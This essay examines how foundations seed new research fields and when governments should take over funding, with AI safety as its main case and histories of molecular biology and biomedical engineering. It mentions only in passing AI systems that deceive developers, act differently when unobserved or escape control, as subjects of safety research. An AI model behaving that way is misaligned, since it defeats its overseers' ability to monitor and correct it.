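# How philanthropic seed funding builds new research fields, and when public funding should follow

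## What a research field is and what seed money pays for

Private foundations and individual donors have often paid for the first work in research areas that no government programme covered. Molecular biology, bioethics and artificial intelligence all received early money of this kind. Seed funding means early grants that start a research area and attract people and later funders. The donor does not expect to support the area permanently. Field-building is the broader work of deliberately creating a research community through grants, fellowships, meetings, posts, journals and training. Private donors and public research funders both need to know what seed funding achieves and when a government should start paying for work that private donors began.

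AI makes both questions pressing because governments already fund capability research. This research makes AI systems able to do more, for example by finding training methods that let a model write longer programs with fewer errors. AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against their developers' intentions. They might test whether a model behaves differently when nothing in its instructions suggests that anyone is checking. The two kinds of research overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. AI safety research became a funded area in 2015, through a round of 37 privately funded grants. AI systems have improved quickly since, so a delay between the first private grants and any public programme may do more harm than it would where the technology changes slowly.

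### From scattered papers to a field

A research field exists once people share a set of problems and some agreed ways of working on them, and once a person can spend a whole career on those problems. People can write about a subject for decades without meeting these conditions, which require students, regular meetings, journals, reviewers who can judge the work, and funders who renew their support every year.

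In *Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network*, Anderson, Crespi and Sayre (2016) traced the change in physics education research, the study of how people learn physics, through joint papers among 760 authors between 1981 and 2010. They measured the largest group in which a chain of co-authors connects every member to every other. That group held 12 per cent of the authors in the 1980s and 1990s and 68 per cent in the 2000s, with most of the rise in 2004 and 2005. For the first fifteen years, established authors had worked mainly with newcomers, most of whom never wrote another paper in the area.

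In the meantime, the area had held its first workshop, in 1997, which became an annual conference. The share of papers with more than one author rose from 53 per cent before that year to nearly 80 per cent after it. Graduate programmes appeared, students started a mailing list, a dedicated journal opened in 2005, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) increased its funding. Anderson and colleagues could rule out growth alone as the explanation, because adding authors without changing how they collaborated would have made the network sparser. They could not separate the effects of the conference, the journal, the students and the funding.

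Many subjects never develop a large, connected research community. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used software to sort 189,000 physics papers into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 of the topics, including quantum computing, separate groups of authors joined into a loose chain and then into one dense community. Work on the mechanical properties of materials produced no large connected group. Random draws of papers from the same archive gave very different networks, so sample size does not explain the pattern. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, emphasize the moment when shared concepts and techniques allow wide collaboration. Donors can pay for conferences, but it is much less clear whether their money can produce shared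 concepts.

Sociologists have a broader account, in which money is one of several factors. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel, who proposed a theory with Neil Gross that treats new fields as something like social movements. On that theory, a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the direction of their discipline. It is more likely to succeed if its members can get grants and jobs, have places to meet potential recruits over a long period, and describe their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the discipline. Frickel and Gross drew these propositions from case studies and offered them as a starting point.

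### Why the first grant is hard to get

Agencies mostly sort proposals by discipline and send them to reviewers from that discipline. A proposal to study whether an AI system could deceive its developers may go to computer scientists who would rather fund faster algorithms, or to philosophers who cannot judge the code. Either panel can rank it below other proposals without being hostile to it.

Australian data are consistent with this. Lindell Bromham and colleagues analysed almost 19,000 proposals made to one national programme over five years, as reported in Asian Scientist's *Interdisciplinary Research Encouraged, But Draws Less Funding*. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded, and this held across research fields and institutions. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer suspects that reviewers are the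 reason, since a specialist may be badly placed to judge how a project plans to combine several kinds of knowledge. That is plausible, but Bromham said the reasons still needed study, and the figures would look the same if the interdisciplinary proposals were simply weaker.

Novelty itself seems to hurt a proposal's chances of funding. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises several studies in which reviewers rated novel proposals lower and applicants with a record of risky research won less funding than others. This affected highly cited scientists as well as beginners. A small field also has few people who can review for it, and many of them will have worked with the applicant. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, NSF has trouble recruiting reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving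 technologies, and plans to start addressing this by revising its conflict-of-interest rules.

Moving to a new subject is risky for a young researcher. It takes months of learning, during which they publish fewer papers, and a hiring committee may not recognise the new field's journals. Grant applications often fail even in settled subjects. NSF reports that researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award, and that only 36 per cent of new investigators in 2020 won their first award at the first attempt. A professor with a permanent post can recover from a couple of lost years, but a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract often cannot. Yet a new field needs postdoctoral researchers more, because they have thirty years of work ahead of them.

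### The tools of seed funding

Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed the early history of several fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* and concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these "often work". He wrote for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The methods he lists include workshops, fellowships, professorships, centres and requests for proposals, and they address different obstacles.

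A request for proposals, or open call, is a funder's public invitation to apply on a stated subject. It gets around a new field's lack of a review panel, because the funder can pick reviewers for that subject alone. The funder also learns who wants to work on the subject. Open Philanthropy found that the opportunities it came across depended heavily on which causes it had said it was interested in, and that it sometimes had to make grants to learn what it could fund. The drawback is relabelling, when applicants describe their existing work in the new field's terms to get the money. Public agencies can use open calls too. *Integration vs segregation* (2024), a study of funding for infectious disease research, recommends both the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges and a British scheme that spans the public research councils.

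Fellowships directly make it easier to switch fields by paying a person for a few years. In the 1970s and 1980s, the legal scholar Henry Manne raised money for, among other things, fellowships that let economics students take a law degree. According to Muehlhauser, 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools. We can't tell how much the fellowships contributed to this, because there is no matching group of economists who wanted one and did not get it.

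When a fellowship ends, its holder needs a job. Seed money can pay for permanent professorships, which provide such jobs and let students see that the subject can support a career. Professors can also teach courses, supervise doctorates and argue for the next appointment. But a professorship costs more than a fellowship, and the money is harder to take back if the subject proves disappointing.

Centres help researchers who would otherwise be the only people in their departments working in the field. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the first money for the Hastings Center, the earliest major institute for bioethics. The center hired researchers, brought in visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal. Another foundation paid to create the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. A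 centre on this scale can supply a field with most of its early reviewers, which is useful but a little worrying because the reviewers all know one another.

Workshops are the cheapest tool and serve the simplest need, which is to introduce people who work on the same problem but have never met. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a two-month summer meeting. His application contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence". An officer of the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The meeting took place at Dartmouth College in 1956. Afterward, military and corporate money increasingly drove computing research, and the foundation's grants mattered less. Capability research therefore had its own seed funding and then follow-on public funding,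 which is government money that enters an area after private donors have started it.

Some research needs buildings or large equipment that no university has, and seed money can pay for them. In the 1930s the same foundation paid for a mechanical computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The machine weighed 100 tons and went into service in 1942. It was one of the last of its type, and digital machines replaced it soon afterwards. Such a purchase ties a university to a subject, whether the choice proves good or bad.

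### How foundations and agencies differ

Philanthropic and public funders differ most visibly in speed. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* mentions a grant that went from proposal to approval in three days. According to FASEB, NSF aims to answer 75 per cent of applicants within six months.

The two also treat failure differently. In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy said it was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, provided that success would be valuable enough. It was reasoning from expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. On this view, a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Coefficient Giving now names some of its own disappointments, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness, after which governments never authorised most of the proposed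 money. A public official has to defend such losses to voters, but nothing forbids an agency from taking a chance on a young field. When choosing among proposals, NSF may give weight to "capacity building in a new and promising research area". It is harder to find reviewers who will rate such a proposal highly enough for that to matter.

Public funders work on a much larger scale than foundations. NSF received about $9.06 billion in the 2024 financial year, evaluated 40,000 proposals and made 11,000 competitive awards. Muehlhauser estimates that the early funding of bioethics, from the late 1960s through the 1970s, totaled $10 million to $20 million. A foundation can start a field with sums of that size, but few could fund a large field for decades.

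A field with one public funder can lose its income as abruptly as a field with one donor, which weakens the case for permanence as another advantage of agencies. A foundation may lose interest, or may choose a spend-down, using up all its assets by a set date and closing. Public money has also been unreliable in the United States recently. NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculated that NSF's six older research directorates lost 16 per cent of their money between the 2024 and 2026 financial years, and the social sciences 40 per cent, although Congress had said that none should fall by more than 5 per cent.

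Agencies answer to more people than foundations do. NSF publishes audited accounts and has an inspector general, and politicians take an interest in individual programmes. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in federal grantmaking, cites allegations by members of Congress that AI safety grants from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, fell short of sound science. A foundation answers mainly to its board and donors, so it can back an unpopular idea, but few outsiders can stop it if the idea is bad. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its 2016 essay that its staff were sometimes friends with the people best suited to advise it or receive its grants. It accepted some risk of an "echo chamber" because strictly avoiding such relationships would have ruled out some of its best grants. It relied instead on disclosure and a deliberate search for opposing views.

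### Evidence and the counterfactual

Several kinds of evidence bear on what seed funding achieves and when governments should follow. Economists have theories about who should pay for public goods and about absorptive capacity, the amount of money a field can use well in a year. Historians have described how earlier fields grew, and other studies have measured what researchers do after receiving a grant. AI safety research has its own funding record, and governments have funded work on the risks of genomics and nanotechnology.

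None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the grant. From his reading, Muehlhauser thought bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but he added that it was "hard to know for sure". The histories also favour successes. When Open Philanthropy reviewed a casebook of 100 high-achieving foundation projects, it found no failures to compare them with and often only a weak argument that the foundation had made the difference. Statistical studies come closer to an answer by comparing researchers who won grants with similar researchers who did not, but they cover papers and careers, and a whole field has no such comparison group. Physics education research formed only once, and its conference, journal and extra public money all came within about a decade, so their effects are hard to separate.

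## What economics says about who should pay and when

Firms do too little research, according to the standard economic explanation, because a firm pays the whole cost of a discovery but keeps only part of the benefit. It therefore turns down projects that would be worth their cost to society. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) set out this argument, and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave it a more general form. The argument supports public funding for much but not all AI safety research. When a government should begin depends on other factors, namely how soon the technology will arrive, what funders can learn by waiting, and how many people can do the work.

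### Why firms pay for too little research

Arrow started from the idea that research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Anyone who does pay for it can copy it cheaply and resell it. Patents help only partly, because no patent office could trace everyone who owes something for using a finding. In Arrow's example, a laboratory discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. Every manufacturer that uses the metal for that reason owes the laboratory something, and so does the next researcher who builds on the discovery by testing related metals.

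Research is also risky, and firms cannot easily insure against failure. An insurer that paid out whenever a project failed would leave the researchers with little reason to make it succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, which Arrow considered an imperfect solution. When a firm does manage to charge for a finding, any price keeps some users away. Society gains most when the finding is free, because letting another factory use it costs almost nothing.

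Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because its results are used mainly in further research, whose value nobody can predict. Nelson emphasised that a successful basic finding often has practical value in more fields than a single firm is likely to work in. He granted that the case was not conclusive, because basic research is not a uniform good whose cost in public and private laboratories we can simply compare.

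Nearly fifty years later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written. But he no longer thought it was enough to describe universities as a remedy for market failure, because they have their own traditions and ways of working. He still wanted basic findings to be public. Progress comes from many people trying competing ideas, and a company with a patent on the underlying science can shut some of them out. So where researchers work matters as well as who pays them. A subsidy to a company that keeps its results secret may do much less for a field than the same sum spent at a university that publishes them.

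### How well AI safety research fits

Much AI safety research resembles the research that Nelson and Arrow described. A developer that finds and publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model also makes its competitors' models safer, and they pay nothing. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects too little investment in safety research, both for this reason and because the upfront costs are high. Trout also argues that AI companies share a reputation, so a disaster at one of them, an "AI Three Mile Island", could devastate the whole industry. Each company therefore gains from its competitors' caution and has some reason to let them pay for it.

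But a firm also gains from safe products, because customers avoid a model that insults them or deletes their files. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies using it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier and the agencies can each pay for more safety training. In Tsoy's model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates do not cover the full value of a safer language model.

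Tsoy considered everyday errors that extra training data can reduce, and left out catastrophic risks, for which the case for public money is strongest. Firms have good reason to pay for research that stops a chatbot from embarrassing them, but less reason to study whether a much more capable system might escape their control, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

The usual explanation for such neglect is that a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Trout found little evidence of this problem among the major AI developers and put more weight on the race for market share and on psychological biases in young companies backed by venture capital. That may be right for accidents that end in a lawsuit, but a catastrophe as large as some safety researchers fear might leave no court to award damages.

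*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests how large the shortfall could be. It models how much consumption a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up to be certain that advanced AI will go well. Even with a probability of catastrophe at the very bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year. Actual spending on safety research is close to zero per cent. The result is a good reason to take the subject seriously but a poor guide to a budget, because the planner's payment removes the danger completely and nobody knows how to buy that at any price.

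### Why the argument gives no date

Arrow thought that, in principle, a government should increase research funding until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere. In practice, he hoped only that officials could estimate the returns on past research and adjust their spending to match, but a new field has no past returns. According to an essay on BBVA OpenMind, a website run by a Spanish bank, knowing that science often brings unexpected benefits does not help a government decide how large its science budget should be or how to divide it among fields.

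Firms can also neglect a subject long before anyone could study it usefully. In 1900 no company was paying for research on the safety of nuclear reactors. A public programme would have achieved nothing, because scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938.

The argument also does not settle whether governments or donors should provide the money. Arrow wanted it to come from "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", and a foundation fits that description as well as a ministry does. He also cited the economist Charles Hitch's view that governments are biased against risky research. If Hitch was right, foundations have an advantage in making the first grants, and governments' larger budgets matter more later.

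### Waiting or starting early

Waiting is valuable when a funder expects to learn something. Suppose a foundation can afford one of two short research projects, only one of which will work, and it cannot tell which. If it pays now, it has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly. If it waits a year, it will know which project works, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology will arrive before then, too early for the results to be useful. Waiting therefore gives it a 90 per cent chance of useful results. Paying now would be better only if the technology were more likely than not to arrive within the year.

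This assumes that the knowledge arrives without anyone paying for it, but often somebody has to do research to get it. Arrow recommended funding a wide variety of studies at the beginning and dropping the less promising ones as results came in. A funder can therefore make small grants early and hold back the larger sums. The 2015 round of AI safety grants partly followed this pattern. According to *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Future of Life Institute planned to reserve $4 million for whichever areas emerged as most promising.

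In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should work on dangers that might destroy humanity's future. His main reason for delay was poor foresight, or "nearsightedness". Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Experts surveyed shortly before had given a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI.

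Ord's other considerations favoured an early start for certain kinds of work. It is better to correct a field's direction before many people have followed the wrong one. Training is worth more to someone with a whole career ahead. An hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Researchers also have to do some work in sequence, so hiring more people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this last consideration, because business examples suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

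He concluded that the next decade should go mostly to direction, training and growth, and later decades more to research on specific risks. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was real or persuade academics to take it seriously. Seed funding for a research field mostly falls under that exception. A commenter on the post went further, arguing that people who only talk about research attract others who like talking about it, so a movement has to do interesting research to attract researchers.

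In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) added a reason for early research that Ord had not considered. Only people working now can do anything about a danger that arrives in ten years, while many others will have a chance to work on one that is fifty years away. He compared research that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years with research that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. He assumed that, when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Going from 100 to 200 years of work then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra year matters less the more work others will do.

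Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates and used the medians. They thought AI in the nearer period was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the later one. They judged current research to be 1.5 times as relevant to the nearer problem, and expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives the value of nearer-term research relative to longer-term research:

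0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

Cotton-Barratt then replaced the assumption that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. He assumed instead that early work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase in all the work done so far leaves the total 1 per cent higher at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and no longer on the date of the deadline. His colleagues' median estimate was that the longer-term problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. This reverses the earlier answer, making longer-term research about 1.5 times as valuable as nearer-term research. The estimates were rough, and the one for total future work came from five people whose answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. He drew only the weak conclusion that people should probably do more to prepare for early AI.

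In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) also favoured early spending, but on different grounds. Gan modelled an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research during a dangerous period of about 18 months. Safety knowledge lasts, so what researchers learn in the first month reduces the danger in every month that follows. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Committing a fixed share to safety research before knowing how well it would work had little downside, unless the research also made AI more capable.

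Some earlier models of economic growth imply the opposite, that a society should move resources towards safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption matters less to rich people. Gan's result differs partly because the danger in his model ends after a short period, and partly because he counts services lost to customers equally at every date. A government that expects a few dangerous years therefore has more reason to spend early than one that expects the danger to last for generations.

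Ord returned to the question of timing twelve years later in *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. He argued that the uncertainty would probably last until the events were happening, so waiting for it to clear would mean acting too late. He still saw value in founding research fields and training students. He put the chance of such AI within five years at one in five, so a project needing five years to pay off keeps about 80 per cent of its value. A commenter who gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research within five years thought most people should concentrate on the near term. On that forecast, the same project keeps only half its value. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said governments should prepare for early AI while also building institutions that may need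 many years.

### How much money a young field can use

Even a government that wants to start immediately may not be able to spend much at first. We can estimate a field's absorptive capacity, the amount of money it can use in a year, by multiplying the number of able researchers by the yearly cost of each. A hypothetical field with 60 able researchers, each costing $250,000 a year, can use $15 million. If a government offered that field $100 million for the year, there would be no qualified researchers to use the other $85 million.

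Officials could leave the $85 million unspent, but they often face pressure to use their budgets. They could raise the pay of the same 60 people, but this buys little extra research. They could also lower their standards, but this encourages researchers to relabel their existing work to qualify for the money.

If the workforce doubles every two years, capacity after *t* years is $15 million × 2^(*t*/2) and reaches $100 million after about five and a half years, when the field has 400 researchers. If the technology arrives in four years, the field will have only 240 researchers by then and be able to use $60 million a year. A programme that set each year's budget by the number of researchers at the start of the year would have spent about $109 million of the $400 million available over the four years, because there would have been too few researchers to fund.

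To use the full $100 million by the fourth year, the field would have to grow from 60 researchers to 240, doubling about every 17 or 18 months. Public funders might therefore pay for training before they pay for many research projects. A one-year fellowship might prepare an experienced computer scientist in time, but a five-year doctorate would finish too late. The field would also have to train 180 people, three for every researcher it began with, and supervising them would take time from research. If the technology is twenty years away, doctorates and permanent professorships become a much better use of the money.

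Larger grants alone would not remove the shortage. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, found that the median grant at large American research universities was $300,000 over three years. They asked professors how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would change their research. Realistic changes in size or length moved the probability of choosing a given strategy, such as taking on riskier projects, by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham concluded that the terms of a grant affect who applies more than what the winners do. This suggests designing grants for a young field to bring in new people.

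One weakness of the formula is that the cost per researcher varies. Some AI safety experiments need a great deal of computing power. If each of the 60 researchers could make good use of another $1 million of computing a year, capacity would rise at once from $15 million to $75 million. A theorist who works at a whiteboard could not use the extra money. A funder therefore needs to know both how many researchers are available and what kind of work they do. The same facts determine whether the field could make good use of a fixed share of a large budget, such as the third of AI research spending that some researchers have proposed for safety and ethics.

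### When one funder's money attracts or displaces another's

When a government starts funding a field, private donors and firms may change what they do. One funder's money can attract money from others, which is called crowding in, or displace it, which is called crowding out. Economists can derive either result, depending on what they assume.

Public funding can completely crowd out private giving, leaving a field with no more money than before. For example, a donor might give a field $20 million a year and care only about the field's total funding. If the government taxes her an extra $5 million and gives it to the same field, she can cut her gift to $15 million. That leaves her and the field exactly where they were, and since she chose that position before, she will choose it again. The result changes if the government taxes other people instead, because she is then better off and may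 give some of the gain to the field. It also changes if she values giving for its own sake, or if the public agency pays for different research. Once the government gives more than $20 million, the field's funding must grow, because she cannot cut her gift below zero.

Whether public funding displaces or helps companies' own research depends on the kind of research it supports. In *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), ITIF, a think tank that favours such funding, quotes the Heritage Foundation's claim that government technology programmes crowd out private investment. ITIF replies that companies build on public discoveries, which make their own research more productive. Both claims can be true of different projects. A public laboratory displaces a company's work if it develops what the company was about to develop, but it helps companies if it explains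 why a technique they can use works. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) likewise argues for public support of basic science on the grounds that open, exploratory research complements and guides companies' applied work.

In AI safety, public funding could reduce some kinds of private work and increase others. In Tsoy's model, the agencies' own safety training adds to what the supplier has already done, and each improvement is worth less than the one before. If a public body gave away safety training data of the same kind, the agencies would have less reason to collect their own. A public discovery about how to detect deception could make a company's own tests more useful and lead it to run more of them.

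Funders can also displace one another by competing for researchers. If foundations already support the 60 researchers in the example full-time, a new public programme can only raise their pay or move them to different projects. This assumes that the supply of researchers is fixed, which is reasonable for a year or two. Over longer periods, better pay attracts people from other subjects. How quickly they move depends on how hard it is for them to switch, which economists have tried to measure.

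A first grant crowds in further funding only if it changes something for the next funder. It may cover part of a fixed cost. If a research centre needs $5 million to open and no agency will pay more than $2 million, a donor's $3 million makes the agency's contribution worthwhile. An early grant may also show that researchers can make progress on a subject, which helps only if the agency doubted it and trusts the evidence. Fellowships can increase the number of good applicants to a later public programme, provided the fellows don't leave the field for better-paid capability research.

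A foundation has a reason to fund a field early and then move on if it expects public money to follow. But if the government expects the foundation to stay, it has a reason to hold back, and each may wait for the other to pay. If a field doubles every two years only while someone is paying for training, a two-year gap in funding leaves it with half as many researchers at every later date as it would otherwise have had.

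## Fields that foundations started and governments took over

Foundations funded molecular biology, biomedical engineering, oceanography and artificial intelligence early on, and the US government later became a much larger funder of each. The wait for public money ranged from about seven to twenty-five years and was shortest where the armed forces wanted the research.

### Warren Weaver's programme in biology

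Between the world wars, foundations were the most important patrons of American university science. According to Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), government and industry spent more on research overall, but they designed and carried out that research themselves. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, describes the Rockefeller Foundation as the "Main Event" in basic biology until the war. It also dates more than $1 million of the foundation's medical spending to 1902, but the foundation was not created until 1913. The money may have come through the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, which dates from 1901.

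For most of its first two decades, the Rockefeller Foundation avoided choosing among scientists. The Rockefeller boards put $45 million into the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all of it for buildings and endowments, and mostly at a few major institutions. The officers worried that critics would accuse a rich private body of dictating research. By the mid-1920s, however, American universities had grown too large for a foundation with a fixed endowment to influence this way. The foundation reorganised in 1928 and decided to concentrate on research itself.

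Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist from the University of Wisconsin, took over the natural sciences division in 1932. He thought biology could advance much faster with the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry. An ultracentrifuge, for example, spins a solution so fast that large molecules separate by size and weight. X-ray crystallography uses the way a crystal scatters X-rays to determine how its atoms are arranged. Isotopes, which are forms of an element with different atomic weights, can serve as labels. A chemist can build heavy hydrogen into a fat, feed the fat to an animal and then trace where the hydrogen goes in the body.

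Weaver's first plan covered subjects as far apart as the atmosphere, genetics and psychology. The foundation's president, Max Mason, cut most of it, and the trustees ended the last few grants in earth science in 1934. Money was short because the yield on the foundation's securities had fallen from 6.59 per cent in 1929 to 4.21 per cent in 1933. Kohler thinks the shortage helped Weaver by leaving him with one coherent theme, the physics and chemistry of living things, and removing subjects that would probably have distracted him.

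Weaver chose people by visiting them. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, he and his staff made 531 visits to 312 laboratories in the United States and 17 European countries in the first three years. They looked for physicists and chemists whose methods might answer a biological question, and tried to persuade them individually that they could break the most new ground in biology. Weaver relied on committees of outside experts at first but increasingly made the choices himself. Because qualified reviewers were scarce, he learned enough about the subject to judge proposals with a small staff.

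He mainly gave grants for single projects, usually about $6,700 a year for three years. Most of these projects applied a physical technique to a biological problem and brought biologists together with physicists or chemists. In 1934 the chemist Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University received a grant for experiments with heavy water. Another went to Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh, who used radioactive isotopes to study how the body works.

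By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. If all 39 were of the usual size and length, they cost about $780,000. The programme grew as the economy recovered. Kay puts the division's grants and fellowships for the new biology in the millions of dollars in *Molecules, Cells, and Life*.

Weaver tried to find subjects where a modest sum would make a difference. He gave little to nutrition because government agencies and drug companies already supported it. Biophysics was neglected, but it had hardly any departments. He wrote in 1938 that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because they had little chance of a permanent job. Building the field would have required paying for professorships, laboratories and training, which the foundation was unwilling to do.

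Biochemistry already had departments, jobs and students, so new techniques could produce results there quickly. Weaver gave most of his biochemistry grants to people from outside the discipline, including organic chemists, physicists and mathematicians, and passed over its older American leaders.

Several people objected when the trustees reviewed the foundation's work in 1934. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute, argued that Weaver's plan would tempt scientists into subjects for the sake of the grants. He thought he could point to projects whose main merit was fitting the foundation's scheme. This was an early complaint about relabelling. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led the review, conceded that institutions would suddenly become enthusiastic about any subject a foundation said it liked.

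David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, supported the programme but expected only a slow build-up of knowledge that might matter greatly in a few decades. Another trustee, alarmed by the Depression, wanted to spend much of the foundation's money on studying crime. Fosdick kept the programme going. The trustees' spending cuts even gave Weaver more control, because they ended grants that universities could spend as they wished.

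In 1936 Weaver admitted that a considerable part of his grants had paid for more research without changing the kind of research people did. But he believed that some of the work, such as Linus Pauling's research, would not have happened without them. He had first called the programme "vital processes" and then "experimental biology". In the foundation's 1938 annual report he used the term "molecular biology", which he is usually credited with inventing.

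The federal government became involved during the Second World War. In 1941 it set up an office for war research, which made contracts with universities and had a medical committee that paid for research on penicillin, other drugs and blood substitutes. Kay describes how biologists campaigned after the war for a secure place in federal science. Congress created NSF in 1950, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, expanded greatly.

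In 1951 Weaver presented a plan to move the foundation's money out of molecular biology, and he turned his own attention to agriculture. The Rockefeller Archive Center credits him with planning this exit, while CSPO writes that federal money had displaced the foundation's against his advice. Both accounts can be true if he opposed the federal takeover and then adapted to it. By 1951 the programme had run for 18 years, the last ten of them after the first wartime contracts.

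### How much credit the foundation deserves

Historians agree that the foundation was a major supporter of this research but disagree about how much difference its support made. *A report on scientific branch creation*, a forum post that recommends an essay on the subject, credits Weaver with having "basically created" molecular biology. Kohler's claim is narrower, since many biologists already wanted to use physics and chemistry, including geneticists who hoped to explain the gene in chemical terms. Kohler also thinks the choice of field was partly luck. The division's previous director, a plant physiologist who favoured research relevant to forestry, resigned in 1931 after less than a year.

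In Kohler's view, Weaver did change biochemistry. By the late 1930s the field had a new generation of researchers who could use isotopes and ultracentrifuges, many of them from the foundation's programme. The evidence for Weaver's influence is fairly good, because the grants went mostly to outsiders whom the discipline's leaders might not have chosen.

Kay gives the foundation more credit, writing that its policy "created a hybrid discipline" by paying for projects that crossed the boundaries between genetics, biochemistry, physiology and other subjects. In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), she argues that the field's development was not random. Yet her survey describes other causes, such as the arrival of scientists who had fled the Nazis. One of them, Erwin Chargaff, made a key discovery about DNA at Columbia in the 1940s.

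The historian Pnina Abir-Am is the main critic of the standard story. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) summarises her argument that the Rockefeller Foundation sped up the use of molecular methods in the life sciences but did not directly bring about molecular biology, which Abir-Am dates to the 1960s. She described the programme as a "colonisation" of biology by physics. The foundation was one of the steadiest funders between 1930 and 1960, but García Deister explains that this doesn't mean it was important to the discipline's emergence.

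Part of this dispute is about when the field began. Weaver's grants were central if it began in the 1930s, when biologists started using physical instruments, but less so if it began in the 1960s, when governments had been paying for much of the research for over a decade. The foundation also did not foresee the field's most famous discovery, the structure of DNA. In the 1930s most biochemists believed that proteins explained heredity, and few studied DNA. Weaver paid for a great deal of protein research, including The Svedberg's work with the ultracentrifuge, but he also paid for methods that could be used on other molecules. CSPO names the foundation as the main initial funder of the Cambridge laboratory where Francis Crick and James Watson discovered DNA's structure in 1953.

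The grants did not make the field a safe career. According to the same forum post, scientists who moved into molecular biology in the mid-1940s still saw it as a gamble, more than ten years after the programme began. Biophysics lacked the usual departments and societies until well into the 1950s, although Kay thinks its techniques had a major effect on biology. A donor can therefore change what scientists do without creating a field where they can find jobs.

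### The Whitaker Foundation and biomedical engineering

The Whitaker Foundation paid for the kind of institution-building in biomedical engineering that the Rockefeller Foundation had declined to attempt in biophysics. Biomedical engineering uses engineering to solve medical problems, for example by building better scanners or growing cartilage on an artificial scaffold. The foundation was established in 1976 with money from Uncas Whitaker, who did not want it to outlast its purpose and become a bureaucracy. According to *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005), the foundation's committee chose the field because it thought heavy spending over a short period could make a significant difference there.

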